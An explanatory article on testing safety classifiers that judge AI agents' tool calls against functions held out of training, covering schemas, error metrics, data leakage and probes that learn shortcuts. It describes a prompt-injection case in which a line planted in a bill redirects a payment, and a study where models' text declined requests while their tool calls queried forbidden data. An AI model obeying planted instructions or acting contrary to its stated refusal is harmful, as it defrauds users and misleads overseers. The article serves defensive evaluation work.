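# Testing Whether Safety Classifiers for Tool Calls Work on Functions They Were Not Trained On

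## Tool calls, function schemas and the detectors that judge them

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that it can operate, such as a mailbox, a code repository or a bank account. The model produces only text, so to act, it writes a request in a fixed format, which program code reads and carries out. The requested operation is called a function (papers also say "tool" or "API"), and the request is a function call. Unlike harmful text, a harmful call can do damage before anyone reads it, such as by transferring money, so developers have begun to place a second model between the agent and its functions. This risk detector, which many papers call a guard, guardrail or safety classifier, labels each proposed call safe or unsafe before it runs. Developers train and test the detector on a particular set of functions, but in use it also has to classify calls to other functions,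 and a good test score doesn't show how well it will do on those.

Such detectors already replace human approval in everyday work. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stopped looking closely at what they approved. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. In auto mode, a classifier judges the calls that fixed permission rules have not already settled.

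### How an agent calls a function

OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, describes tool calling in five steps. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of available functions. The model returns a call, the application executes it, and the application sends back the result. The model then answers the user or makes further calls. A detector checks each call before the application executes it.

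What the model knows about a function comes from its schema, a machine-readable definition that gives the function's name, a description, and its parameters with their types. A payment function might have this one:

```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "send_payment",
  "description": "Send money from the user's account.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "recipient": {"type": "string", "description": "Payee's account number"},
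      "amount": {"type": "number", "description": "Amount in euros"},
      "memo": {"type": "string", "description": "Note shown to the payee"}
    },
    "required": ["recipient", "amount", "memo"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "strict": true
}
```

An agent with an electricity bill to pay could then produce this call:

```json
{
  "name": "send_payment",
  "arguments": {"recipient": "40-771-882", "amount": 120, "memo": "March electricity"}
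}
```

The descriptions are ordinary prose, written by whoever made the function, and the format has no field for how dangerous the function is. The nearest thing to one comes from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for packaging functions into "servers" that any compatible agent can connect to. An MCP definition may carry annotations, which are optional hints about behaviour, such as whether the function only reads data or also changes something. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, software assumes by default that a function without annotations can make changes. The specification also requires the agent's software to distrust annotations unless they come from a trusted server, because whoever writes a harmful function also writes its annotations. Function names are also unreliable, since they need to be unique only within one server, and two servers can each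 offer a `search` that does different things.

### What a risk detector receives

Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, write the detector's task as a mathematical function. With their symbols spelled out as words, it reads:

y = f(call, history, request, schemas)

Here y is the safety label, "call" is the proposed action, "history" is every earlier action and its result, "request" is what the user asked for, and "schemas" are the definitions of the available functions, if the detector has access to them. Mou and colleagues count the agent's stated reasoning as part of the proposed action, so their detector receives that reasoning along with the call.

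A detector that reads only an agent's text will miss cases where the text declines a request but the tool calls carry it out. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, improper requests in fields such as pharmaceuticals and finance, and found such cases in every model. One model wrote that it had to follow data protection protocols but queried the forbidden clinical data in the same interaction. Even with a system prompt that told the models to verify authorisation before calling anything, 219 such cases remained.

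Detectors differ in how much of this input they use and in what does the judging.

The detectors that need the least computation are small text classifiers, which turn a string into a score for each of a few classes. *SilentCall* (2026) trains one with 66 million parameters that takes only the function's name and arguments as input. Its training set has about 11,700 calls, which a larger model generated and labelled; 74% run shell commands, 17% handle files and 9% send email. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) puts older methods such as support vector machines in the same family, along with Meta's PromptGuard, a compact classifier that runs on an ordinary processor.

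A fine-tuned language model is a larger detector, often with several billion parameters, that developers have trained further on labelled examples of safe and unsafe behaviour. It can process a long history and produce explanations for its ratings. TS-Guard, which Mou and colleagues built from a seven-billion-parameter model, writes a short analysis and assesses whether the user's request is harmful and whether the call is connected to an attack before it rates the call.

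A prompted general-purpose model relies on instructions instead of special training. OpenAI's *Auto-review* takes roughly this approach. When Codex, the company's programming agent, requests an action outside its sandbox, a separate reviewer agent decides whether to allow it and gives a rationale. The benefit of using a larger model is unclear. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (June 2026) found no earlier systematic comparison of modern small classifiers with large-model judges on adversarial safety tasks.

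A probe is a simple classifier that takes as input the agent's activations, the numbers a network computes between its layers. *PRISM* (2026) recorded the activations at the last token of the input, before the model had written anything, and fitted a logistic regression at each layer to predict whether the response would contain an unsafe call. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, layer 18 of 32 gave the best predictions. Such a probe needs access to the agent's internals and makes its prediction before there is a call to inspect. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier work that a probe may separate the classes by nuisance cues, features of the data that happen to accompany the label, unless the test controls for them.

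A detector's inputs matter a lot when the function is new. The *SilentCall* classifier would have to judge an unfamiliar function from its name and the values in the call. A detector that also receives the schema can use the function's description, which helps if the description is accurate.

### Where the risk lies

Mou and colleagues identified four patterns of risk in agent logs from four existing safety datasets and built their benchmark, TS-Bench, around them. Two patterns concern what triggers an unsafe call, which may be a malicious user or an instruction that a third party has planted in data the agent reads (prompt injection). The other two concern the call itself, which may use a harmful function or pass dangerous arguments to a harmless one. Either trigger can lead to either kind of call.

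If a user tells the agent to pay a seller of stolen card numbers, the request is malicious, but the resulting call to the payment function may look like any other purchase. In another case, an honest user asks the agent to pay the electricity bill, but someone has added a line to the bill that directs software to use a different account. The agent calls `send_payment` with a plausible amount, a plausible memo and the thief's account number. The call alone contains no sign of the theft, so a detector also needs the history, which contains the added line, and the user's request, which doesn't mention a change of account.

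Arguments can also carry risk in plainer ways, such as an amount of 12,000 euros on a bill for 120. In a pharmaceutical example from Cartagena and Teixeira, the function `query_clinical_data` is acceptable with the argument `adverse_events_summary` but forbidden with `patient_records`. Sometimes the function itself is the problem, whatever its arguments, as with one called `drain_wallet`. However, only about half of the attack functions behind Agent Security Bench, one of the four datasets, are openly malicious by their names and descriptions.

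Some of these risks are probably harder than others to detect in calls to functions the detector was not trained on. A criminal request or a planted instruction can show up in text that has little to do with the function's definition. But to recognize a dangerous argument, or a harmful function with a bland name, the detector must infer what the function does.

### Counting the errors

A detector can err by passing an unsafe call or by flagging a safe one. The table gives the counts for two detectors that Mou and colleagues ran on the same 1,220 proposed calls, 352 unsafe and 868 safe. The detectors are GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model working from a prompt, and Qwen3Guard, a model designed to moderate chat text. The counts and rates were calculated from the published accuracy, recall and F1.

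| | How to compute it | GPT-4o | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe calls flagged | count | 352 | 6 |
| Unsafe calls passed | count | 0 | 346 |
| Safe calls flagged | count | 540 | 13 |
| Safe calls passed | count | 328 | 855 |
| Recall | unsafe flagged ÷ all unsafe | 100% | 1.7% |
| False-positive rate | safe flagged ÷ all safe | 62.2% | 1.5% |
| Accuracy | correct labels ÷ all calls | 55.7% | 70.6% |
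| Balanced accuracy | (recall + share of safe calls passed) ÷ 2 | 68.9% | 50.1% |
| F1 | 2 × unsafe flagged ÷ (2 × unsafe flagged + both kinds of error) | 56.6% | 3.2% |

For most purposes, plain accuracy ranks Qwen3Guard and GPT-4o in the wrong order. Qwen3Guard scores 15 points higher even though it misses nearly every unsafe call, because most of the calls are safe. A detector that never flagged anything would score 71.1%. Balanced accuracy gives both classes equal weight, so a detector that can't distinguish safe calls from unsafe ones scores 50% whatever the mix. GPT-4o's perfect recall is also weak evidence that it is a good detector, since it flags more than six in ten safe calls.

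F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged calls that are unsafe. Unlike balanced accuracy, it depends on the proportion of unsafe calls in the data. If GPT-4o kept the same recall and false-positive rate on traffic with one unsafe call in a thousand, only about one in 620 flagged calls would be unsafe, and its F1 would drop below 1%. So if two sets of functions have different proportions of unsafe calls, a gap in F1 between them doesn't necessarily mean that the detector handles one set worse.

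Many detectors output a risk score and block a call when the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more unsafe calls but also blocks more safe ones. *SkillScreen* (2026), a detector for malicious "skills" (add-on packages for agents), was tuned for recall near 99%. It reached 98.7 to 99.1% on one dataset, with a false-positive rate of 20.1 to 23.9%. Its thresholds corresponded to raw model probabilities between 0.008 and 0.018, so it could flag a skill that the model rated only 1 or 2% likely to be malicious. The *SilentCall* classifier has no tuned threshold and picks the most likely of its three classes. It caught all 3,181 malicious shell calls in its evaluation but put 1,116 of 6,826 harmless ones, about one in six, in the most dangerous class. A threshold as finely tuned as *SkillScreen*'s depends on the data used to choose it, and a detector's scores for new functions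 may well be higher or lower.

Companies that deploy detectors acknowledge both kinds of error. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* tells users that the classifier may let some risky actions through and occasionally block benign ones. Measuring the two error rates requires different data. OpenAI used a sample of real internal traffic from March 2026 to check how often its reviewer approved harmless actions, but had to test safety partly on synthetic cases because real traffic contains too few dangerous ones. Published recall figures therefore tend to describe performance on attacks and functions chosen for the test.

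### Functions the makers never saw

The number of public MCP functions rose 36-fold in 13 months, from roughly 4,888 in January 2025 to 177,436 in February 2026, according to *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026). Over the same period, the number of servers able to execute payments rose from 47 to 1,578. AI coding tools speed this up. The share of new servers with traces of these tools rose from 6% to 62% over the period. These figures count what developers published, and many of the functions may see little use.

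They also leave out everything private, which probably accounts for most actual use. Jeremiah Lowin, who created the MCP software library FastMCP, told The Pragmatic Engineer, a technology newsletter, that companies' internal servers get far more use than public ones. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes Garner Health, a healthcare technology company that has connected Claude Code to its core business systems and given it to all 550 employees. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) note in *guardscope* that companies also deploy real-time checks on their agents' calls, though a check can judge only the calls that reach it. An outside supplier will usually have had no chance to train its check on functions that a customer wrote for itself last month. The list of functions can also change while an agent is working, because OpenAI's models can search for further functions and load them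 partway through a task, and an MCP server may change what it offers.

Suppose a company adds `settle_invoice`, with parameters `payee_id`, `value_cents` and `note`. It does what `send_payment` does, but every name has changed and amounts are now in cents, so 120 euros is written as 12000. A detector trained on `send_payment` may have learnt to recognise fraudulent payments in general, or only fraudulent calls to that function. Both kinds of detector can get the same score on a random split, which puts the same functions in the training and test data. To tell them apart, a tester needs a held-out pool, meaning functions that appear nowhere in the detector's training.

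## How a held-out function pool is built and checked

A held-out pool is useful only if none of its functions influenced the detector. This is hard to ensure because large catalogues contain many functions that do the same job, and public training sets often reuse data from one another. The most detailed accounts of what goes wrong come from research on how agents choose and use functions. Chakraborty, Trieu and Gupta (2026), in *STUN-Bench*, audited a benchmark and found its "unseen" tools throughout its training data. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EO-GYM*, trained an agent to analyse satellite images and withheld some of its functions from training. Wu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *When History Lies*, tested agents on six functions that were never the correct answer in training.

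None of these studies tested a risk detector. Detector tests can use the same methods and are open to the same mistakes, but the studies' scores don't show how well a detector would do on new functions. An agent has to name the right function, so a new function means a new answer, while a detector answers "safe" or "unsafe" whatever the function is. A detector's score may therefore drop more or less than an agent's when the functions change.

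### The procedure

1. Group functions that do the same thing under different names. `send_payment` and `settle_invoice` belong in one group although they have no names in common. Software can shortlist likely matches by comparing descriptions, but a person should confirm them, since similar wording doesn't guarantee a similar effect. Overlap is common in large catalogues. When two annotators checked 50 of the STUN-Bench test requests, they found 10 for which some other tool would have served at least as well as the official answer.

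2. Assign whole groups to training or to test. If the tester splits function by function, `send_payment` can land in training and `settle_invoice` in the test, which makes the test easier than it looks. Calls from one agent session also belong together, because they share account numbers, wording and a user. Wu and colleagues put each complete session on one side of the split for this reason.

3. Keep safe and unsafe calls to every test function. If every call to one function is unsafe and every call to another is safe, a detector can get a perfect score by judging the function and ignoring the arguments. A function such as `drain_wallet`, which has no safe use, is better reported separately.

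4. Remove training items that mention a test function. The obvious ones are those in which the detector judges a call to it. But the function can also turn up in the session's history, or in the list of available schemas, and a detector that reads those inputs could learn from them.

5. Fix the model and the threshold before opening the test pool, using only training functions. Wu and colleagues picked their model versions on validation data and ran both test sets afterwards. A tester who wants to tune a threshold for unfamiliar functions needs a second set of held-out functions for that purpose. Chakraborty and colleagues did something similar when they had to choose a weight for combining two search results: they tuned it on the requests for some held-out tools and scored it on the requests for others.

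6. Report both pools side by side. The transfer gap is the score on unseen calls to training functions minus the score on the held-out pool, for the same detector and threshold. A single average can hide it. In one STUN-Bench comparison, a change to the system left accuracy on familiar tools almost where it was (0.524 before, 0.528 after) and cut accuracy on held-out tools from 0.534 to 0.278.

The margin of error should depend on the number of functions as well as the number of calls. A detector that misreads one function will probably misread many calls to it, so a hundred calls to the same function give much less information than one call to each of a hundred functions. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore calculated their main intervals by resampling the 172 held-out tools, keeping each tool's requests together. In one comparison, a loss of 2.9 points was distinguishable from zero when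 they resampled requests but not when they resampled tools. The test set of Wu and colleagues has 600 cases but only six functions, which is a small sample of the functions an agent might call.

### Degrees of unfamiliarity

"Unseen" can mean several things. For a detector whose training data consists of banking functions, including `send_payment`, the main cases look like this:

| What is new | Example | Nearest ToolBench test group |
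|---|---|---|
| Only the call | `send_payment` to a payee absent from training | Instruction |
| The names | `send_payment` under the name `transfer_funds`, with renamed parameters | None |
| The function, in a known domain | `raise_card_limit` | Tool |
| The domain | `unlock_front_door` | Category |

A random split tests only the first row. `settle_invoice` falls between the second and third rows because it has new names and also gives amounts in cents, which could mislead a detector that has learnt what amounts usually look like.

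Pure renaming is a label-preserving rewrite, meaning that the call looks different but has the same effect and the same correct label. Testing it therefore requires no new labels. Ma and colleagues tested their satellite-image agent with every available function renamed, without retraining it. The agent solved 75% of the questions within three attempts, compared with 74% under the original names. This is good evidence that the agent didn't depend on the names, but it is little evidence of how the agent would handle new functions, because it had trained on the same functions under their original names.

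The distinction between new requests, new tools and new categories goes back at least to ToolBench, a dataset for training agents on more than 16,000 real-world APIs that Qin and colleagues published in 2024. Its test groups carry two labels. The first shows whether a request needs one tool (G1), several from the same category (G2) or several from the same collection (G3). The second shows what is new. According to Chakraborty and colleagues, "instruction" groups contain new requests for training tools, "tool" groups contain unseen tools from familiar categories, and "category" groups contain unseen tools from unseen categories. ToolBench uses six of the nine possible combinations, and StableToolBench, a later benchmark built on it, kept all six.

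The ToolBench paper describes these tools as unseen but gives no procedure for removing them from the training data. The 2024 paper on ToolRerank, a system for reordering search results, addresses this gap by deleting the relevant tools and categories from the training data. The 2026 paper on LoSemB, a retrieval method, uses its own splits and reports that trained retrievers got worse as the share of unseen tools grew.

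### Measuring distance with embeddings

Categories are a crude measure of novelty. Two payment functions can differ a lot, and functions from different categories may be nearly identical, such as one that cancels a hotel booking and one that cancels a restaurant booking. A finer measure uses embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of agreement between two vectors a and b is cosine similarity:

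cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

To place a held-out function f, the tester embeds its schema, compares the result with the embedding of every training schema, and keeps the highest value:

similarity(f) = the largest cos(e(f), e(g)) over all training functions g

Here e(f) is the embedding of f's schema. If `settle_invoice` scores 0.86 against `send_payment`, 0.55 against `get_balance` and 0.31 against `send_email`, its nearest-neighbour similarity is 0.86 and its distance from the training set is 1 − 0.86 = 0.14. The nearest neighbour matters more than the average because one similar function in training may be enough to help the detector. With a value for each held-out function, a tester can check whether the detector's errors rise as similarity falls, which is more informative than one score for the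 whole pool. Distances measured for TS-Bench, the benchmark of Mou and colleagues, are part of the evidence that detectors can judge new tools.

This measure has an important weakness for safety work because it compares the text of functions, not their effects. `enable_account` and `disable_account` will probably be close neighbours, and a function that previews a deletion may be close to one that carries it out. A small distance therefore does not guarantee that a detector can apply what it learnt on one function to the other.

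Similarity scores also depend on the embedding model. Chakraborty and colleagues measured similarity between requests and tool descriptions, and between pairs of requests, but not between pairs of schemas. For the same texts, the average similarity between a request and the description of the correct tool was 0.82 under one model and 0.69 under another, so a cut-off of 0.8 would mean something quite different for each. Models can also disagree about particular pairs. After the team used one model to remove training requests too similar to a test request, a second model with the same cut-off found four more. A tester should name the embedding model and should probably check the closest pairs by hand.

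### The STUN-Bench audit

ToolBench's training pool consists of requests, each labelled with the tools that can serve it. After Chakraborty and colleagues removed junk entries such as tools without a description, the pool held 196,023 items. Research groups use it to train retrievers, which search a catalogue and propose a few tools for each request. StableToolBench supplies the test requests, of which 729 remained after the same cleaning.

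All 729 test requests were in the training pool, identical except for capitalization and spacing. ToolBench's released code for preparing its retriever's training data removes only one list of test requests. This leaves 314 of the original 765 test requests in the data, 311 of them from the two single-tool groups labeled unseen in ToolBench.

The team then tested how well word overlap alone could predict the right tool. They trained a simple text classifier that picks a tool from the words in a request, giving more weight to distinctive words, with no information about what the tools do. Trained on the raw pool, it scored 1.000. They then removed the 1,916 pool items that matched a test request exactly or nearly so (a cosine similarity of at least 0.95) and retrained the classifier on 25,000 of the remaining items. It still scored 0.817, 23 points better than the best system that used a language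 model to choose. Some of the drop from 1.000 may be due to the smaller training set. A stricter cut-off of 0.90 removed 11,800 items and lowered the score to 0.774.

The classifier did so well because deleting the test requests from the pool left other requests for the same tools. Every correct tool in the two "unseen" groups still had requests in the pool that a language model had written from the tool's description and that used much of the same vocabulary. A detector's training data can have the same flaw. If a tester removes duplicate calls to `send_payment` but leaves hundreds of others, the detector is still being tested on a function it was trained on.

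STUN-Bench holds out the 172 tools that are correct answers in the two groups. It deletes the 20,289 items in the filtered pool that are labelled with a held-out tool, and a further 83,114 that only mention one, for example in the request or in the attached descriptions. That leaves 90,704 items, or 47% of the filtered pool. The text classifier then scores zero on the 309 requests that call only for held-out tools, because it can't output a label that wasn't in its training data.

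Deleting mentions removed far more data than deleting labelled items, but it changed the result by only about one point in the team's main experiment. Assuming the same for detectors would be risky, because a detector that receives schemas could learn what a function does from a mention alone.

To measure how much the exposure had helped, the team retrained ToolBench's own retriever three times on each of three versions of its training data. Each score is the share of requests for which the retriever's top five tools included a correct one.

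| Training data | Single-tool, "unseen" tools | Single-tool, "unseen" categories |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.696 | 0.777 |
| Held-out tools removed | 0.330 | 0.307 |
| Random sample of about the same size as the reduced set | 0.705 | 0.827 |

With the held-out tools fully removed, the retriever lost more than half its score on both groups. The random sample rules out the possibility that it did worse just because it had less data. On new requests for training tools, the retriever did about as well without the held-out tools as with them (0.739 against 0.721), so the removal hadn't damaged it in general. The retriever that ToolBench released scores above 0.95 on all of these groups, and Chakraborty and colleagues could not reproduce that or find out why. They compare the three retrained versions only with one another.

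The loss was much smaller for a different retriever. The team trained BGE-base twice, once without the held-out tools and once with them, using the same number of items and steps. The version trained without them found the right tool for 87.3% of the held-out requests, and the version trained with them did so for 92.9%, a difference of 5.6 points (95% interval 3.2 to 8.2). So a leak can account for most of a score or a small part of it, and a tester can't tell which without retraining. The gain also didn't carry over to other tools, as the two versions scored within half a point of each other on a separate collection not derived from ToolBench.

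The same collection was hard for every retriever, but hardest for the one released with ToolBench. That model found the right tool for 97% of the held-out STUN-Bench requests but only 0.5% of those in the separate collection, where guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. Chakraborty and colleagues don't claim to know whether memorisation or a change of domain caused the gap.

Leaks can also change which of two methods looks better. One STUN-Bench experiment tested whether agents choose tools more accurately when the system searches other users' past requests as well as the tool descriptions. Searching past requests raised accuracy from 0.528 to 0.587 when the shared data included every test tool, but lowered it to 0.422 when the held-out tools were removed from that data. Past requests resemble a new request more closely than a description does, so they filled the list of candidates and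 pushed out tools that nobody had used yet.

Few published papers give enough detail to rule out such problems. Chakraborty and colleagues compared statements about sixteen methods that learn from ToolBench data and have reported results on its tests or on StableToolBench. Two were reported to exclude the test requests, and two to exclude the held-out tools. The others may have done so without reporting it. Chakraborty and colleagues did not compare code, and they do not accuse anyone of contamination.

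Test data can also enter training through a dataset with a different name. ToolRet-train, a later collection for training retrievers, contains 532 of the 729 test requests verbatim. In *xLAM*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024) used 3,673 ToolBench APIs to generate 60,000 training examples for a family of agent models. If a developer builds a detector on such a model, the model may already have been trained on functions that are missing from the detector's own training set. Pretraining causes a similar problem, since the data may include public documentation for any well-known API. STUN-Bench doesn't control for pretraining, and "truly unseen" in its name refers only to the shared data and the retriever's training. Newly written functions are the safest choice for a test that has to exclude pretraining exposure as well, and they resemble the private functions that companies will use detectors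 on.

### Functions that can't be separated

Agents use functions in combination, which makes clean splits hard to build. Ma and colleagues gave their agent 35 functions for working with satellite images, such as moving around an image, zooming out, fetching older images of the same place, and switching between ordinary (optical) photographs and radar. They made three splits, trained a separate model for each, and compared it with the same model before training. The table shows the share of questions solved within three attempts.

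| Split | What differs between training and test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal fetching | Functions for older optical images or for older multispectral ones | 8.7% | 21.1% |
| Cross-modal switching | Optical to radar in training, radar to optical in the test | 79.8% | 85.6% |
| Spatial planning | Type of question | 46.5% | 69.3% |

Only the temporal split, which Ma and colleagues call clean, comes close to a held-out pool. In the cross-modal split, supporting functions appear in both training and test data. The spatial split reuses most of the navigation and detection functions, so it mainly tests new questions on known functions, which is the first row in the table of unfamiliarity. It also has the largest gain, almost 23 points. The team left basic navigation functions in training because these functions occur throughout the longer sessions. Fully separating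 the three kinds of data access would have left fewer than ten examples in each split.

Even the temporal split has similar functions on both sides. `get_next_optical_image` and `get_next_multispectral` do the same job for different kinds of image. The cross-modal split separates `get_sar_from_optical` from `get_optical_from_sar` (SAR is a type of radar). An embedding model would very likely place the two functions in each pair close together. The results are useful evidence of transfer between similar functions, but they don't show what the agent would do with an unrelated one.

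Detector tests have an advantage because a detector judges one call at a time, so the judged call can go to a held-out function even if the agent used familiar functions earlier in the session. The tester should then report how much of the history is familiar, because if an attack is visible in the output of a function the detector trained on, the detector may catch it without understanding the held-out function.

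### Test pools with only one kind of case

Wu and colleagues studied agents that have to choose between calling a function and answering the user after something misleading has happened in the conversation, such as a call that used a wrong parameter name or another customer's account. Their data covers airline and retail customer service. They held out six functions, including `get_reservation_details` and `modify_pending_order_address`, and checked that none of them was the correct next call in the training, validation or ordinary test data.

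Wu and colleagues sorted sessions by their final call, which does not keep the held-out functions out of training entirely. A held-out function could still appear earlier in a training conversation or in that conversation's list of available functions. They also say that the six held-out functions are related to functions in the training data, and that their test measures transfer to unseen functions within a familiar family.

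Their results show why a transfer test needs the untrained model as a baseline. Before training, their smallest model made a completely correct call in 58% of the cases with training functions and 62% of those with held-out functions. The best training method for a model and teacher of that size raised these figures to 91% and 74%. Harder test cases can't explain the 17-point gap, because the untrained model scored slightly higher on the held-out functions. Training added 33 points on training functions and 12 on held-out ones, so a little over a third of the improvement transferred.

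The held-out set also can't reveal whether an agent calls functions too readily, because all 600 of its cases require a call. Wu and colleagues excluded cases in which the agent should answer without calling anything, although the ordinary test set has 724 of them. One version of their model, trained only on examples that required a call, did call functions too readily. On the ordinary test set, it made the correct call in 88% of the cases that needed one but held back in only 29% of the cases that didn't. Another version, trained on the correct responses to both kinds of case, held back properly 98% of the time but scored only 25% on the held-out functions. Some of that low score may come from a general reluctance to call functions rather than from the functions being new.

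For a risk detector, the equivalent is a held-out pool that contains only unsafe calls. Without safe calls, the false-positive rate is undefined, and no statistical method can recover it. Accuracy equals recall, and precision is 100% for any detector that flags anything, so a detector that flags every call gets a perfect score. In the comparison by Mou and colleagues, GPT-4o raised many false alarms but would have looked flawless if tested only on the unsafe calls.

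A pool of only unsafe calls is especially misleading for new functions, because unfamiliarity may itself raise a detector's risk scores. If it does, more calls cross the threshold, both safe and unsafe. The detector's recall on the pool rises, and the tester concludes that it handles new functions better than old ones, while users of those functions would find that it keeps blocking ordinary work. A pool of only safe calls has the reverse problem, because a detector that never flags anything looks perfect.

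The pool also needs many safe calls. If a detector raises no false alarms on 100 independent safe calls, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the usual 95% bound of three divided by the number of cases. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 safe calls a day would trigger about 30 false alarms a day. To lower the bound to 0.3%, a tester needs about 1,000 safe calls without a false alarm, or more if many of the calls go to the same few functions.

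## The case that detectors memorise their training tools

Training rewards a detector for giving the right labels, whatever features of the calls it uses. If a feature accompanies the "unsafe" label throughout the training data, the detector can rely on that feature even if it has nothing to do with why the calls are unsafe. Machine-learning researchers call this shortcut learning. The shortcut works on test data where the feature still accompanies the label, and can fail completely on other data.

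Tool-call datasets contain many shortcuts. Function names are the most obvious, because many attacks use a few functions, such as those that send money or run commands. Parameter names can also predict the label if nearly all training calls with a `command` or `password` parameter are unsafe. Style can too. If a team takes its safe calls from real logs and has a language model write the unsafe ones, the two groups will probably differ in length, date formats and the look of their account numbers. These cues can be enough for a high score on familiar functions, so training may do little to make a detector learn about harm.

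### A detector that looks up names

Suppose a dataset has 20 functions with 100 calls each. Ten of the functions have 90% unsafe calls, and the other ten have 10%. Suppose also that a detector ignores the arguments, the history and the user's request. It stores which functions had mostly unsafe calls in training and flags every call to them.

| Functions | Unsafe calls | Safe calls | Detector's label | Correct |
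|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten mostly unsafe | 900 | 100 | Unsafe | 900 of 1,000 |
| Ten mostly safe | 100 | 900 | Safe | 900 of 1,000 |
| Ten new ones | 500 | 500 | The same for all | 500 of 1,000 |

On a random split, this detector scores 90%, with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%. It has no stored entry for new names, so it can only give every call to them the same label. If it flags them all, recall and the false-positive rate are both 100%, and if it passes them all, both are zero. Either way, it scores 50% on a pool with equal numbers of safe and unsafe calls, so the transfer gap is 40 points.

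The example also shows why more training on the same data may not help. Only 200 of the 2,000 calls to the original functions contradict the lookup, so only those calls push the detector towards reading the arguments. A model with millions of parameters can memorise those 200 exceptions instead.

A tester can catch a pure lookup without any new functions by scoring each function separately. The lookup gives the same answer for every call to `send_payment`, so its balanced accuracy on that function is 50%. But this check will miss a detector that has learnt a rule specific to one function, for example that `send_payment` calls with an `amount` above 5,000 are usually fraudulent. That detector could do well on `send_payment` but flag small `settle_invoice` payments, because their amounts are in cents.

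Real detectors probably fall somewhere between a lookup table and a system that fully understands each call. The experiments below give some idea of how close to a lookup table they can be.

### Probes that learnt phrasing

The most direct experiments used text prompts, not tool calls. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes that classify a user's prompt as malicious or benign from a language model's activations. They used seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe on harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset and harmful prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, then tested it on other prompts from the same datasets and on three datasets not used in training. The table gives the range across the seven models.

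| Test data | Measure | Trained with BeaverTailsEval | Trained with ForbiddenQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same datasets | Accuracy | 99.2–100% | 98.8–99.4% |
| Dolly (all harmless) | Share passed | 79.2–87.6% | 89.0–95.2% |
| HarmBench (all harmful) | Share flagged | 10.5–30.5% | 0–7.5% |
| AdvBench (all harmful) | Share flagged | 12.1–43.4% | 0.4–15.2% |

One probe for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model had 99.4% accuracy on familiar data and missed every harmful prompt in HarmBench.

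Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold, so a threshold that no longer suits the data may explain part of the loss, but it can't explain all of it. In nine of the fourteen combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones. No threshold would produce this result if the probe reliably scored harmful prompts higher than harmless ones.

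To find out what the probes had learnt, the team trained them on four sets of harmful prompts, then had GPT-4o make harmless versions by replacing the harmful words while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63 to 92% of these versions as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased some of them, the probes correctly classified 83 to 100% of the rephrased prompts as harmless. The probes also flagged 40 to 80% of a separate set of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process".

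This is strong evidence that the probes relied on phrasing and vocabulary. Some of the harmless versions were in odd English, which may have contributed to the false alarms. The team rephrased only harmless prompts. Rephrasing harmful ones as well would have shown whether the probes had learnt anything about harm besides phrasing.

A naive Bayes classifier, which scores a text only by the words and short word sequences in it, reached 84 to 100% accuracy on the familiar datasets. A high score on those datasets therefore required no understanding of harm, though this doesn't prove that the probes used the same cues. The probes failed on AdvBench whether they were applied to early, middle or late layers, and whether or not the model had instruction training.

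Classifiers may find shortcuts even more easily in tool calls than in prompts, because every call to a function repeats the same name and mostly the same parameters. But these experiments held out datasets rather than functions, and the probes judged whether prompts were harmful rather than calls. The gap Cartagena and Teixeira found between agents' text and their calls is another reason to treat the results as indirect evidence.

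### Risk labels that come from the function

Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, built a probe that uses an agent's activations just before it writes a tool call to predict whether the call will be low, medium or high risk. A sparse autoencoder first converts the activations into a long list of features, few of which are active at once, so people can inspect what each feature responds to. The agents were GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, and the training data came from NVIDIA's Nemotron function-calling dataset.

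Each risk label depends only on which function is called. Tatsat and Shater used groups of keywords to label 920 functions low risk, 27 medium risk and 21 high risk. The low-risk functions mostly look things up, the medium-risk ones include `write_file`, and the high-risk ones include `sendemail` and `python_exec`. A call to `python_exec` therefore counts as high risk even if it only adds two numbers. A lookup table of function names could reproduce these labels almost perfectly.

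The results for GPT-OSS on 987 test calls were:

| True risk | Predicted low | Predicted medium | Predicted high | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (876 calls) | 818 | 40 | 18 | 93.4% |
| Medium (42 calls) | 16 | 24 | 2 | 57.1% |
| High (69 calls) | 17 | 3 | 49 | 71.0% |

The probe labelled 891 calls correctly, an accuracy of 90.3%. This is only 1.5 points above the 88.8% that a detector would score by always answering "low", because 876 of the calls were low-risk. Such a detector would miss every dangerous call. The probe missed 20 of the 69 high-risk calls and rated 17 of those 20 as low. For Gemma, the probe's accuracy was 88.5%, compared with 86.7% for always answering "low", and it missed 28 of 89 high-risk calls.

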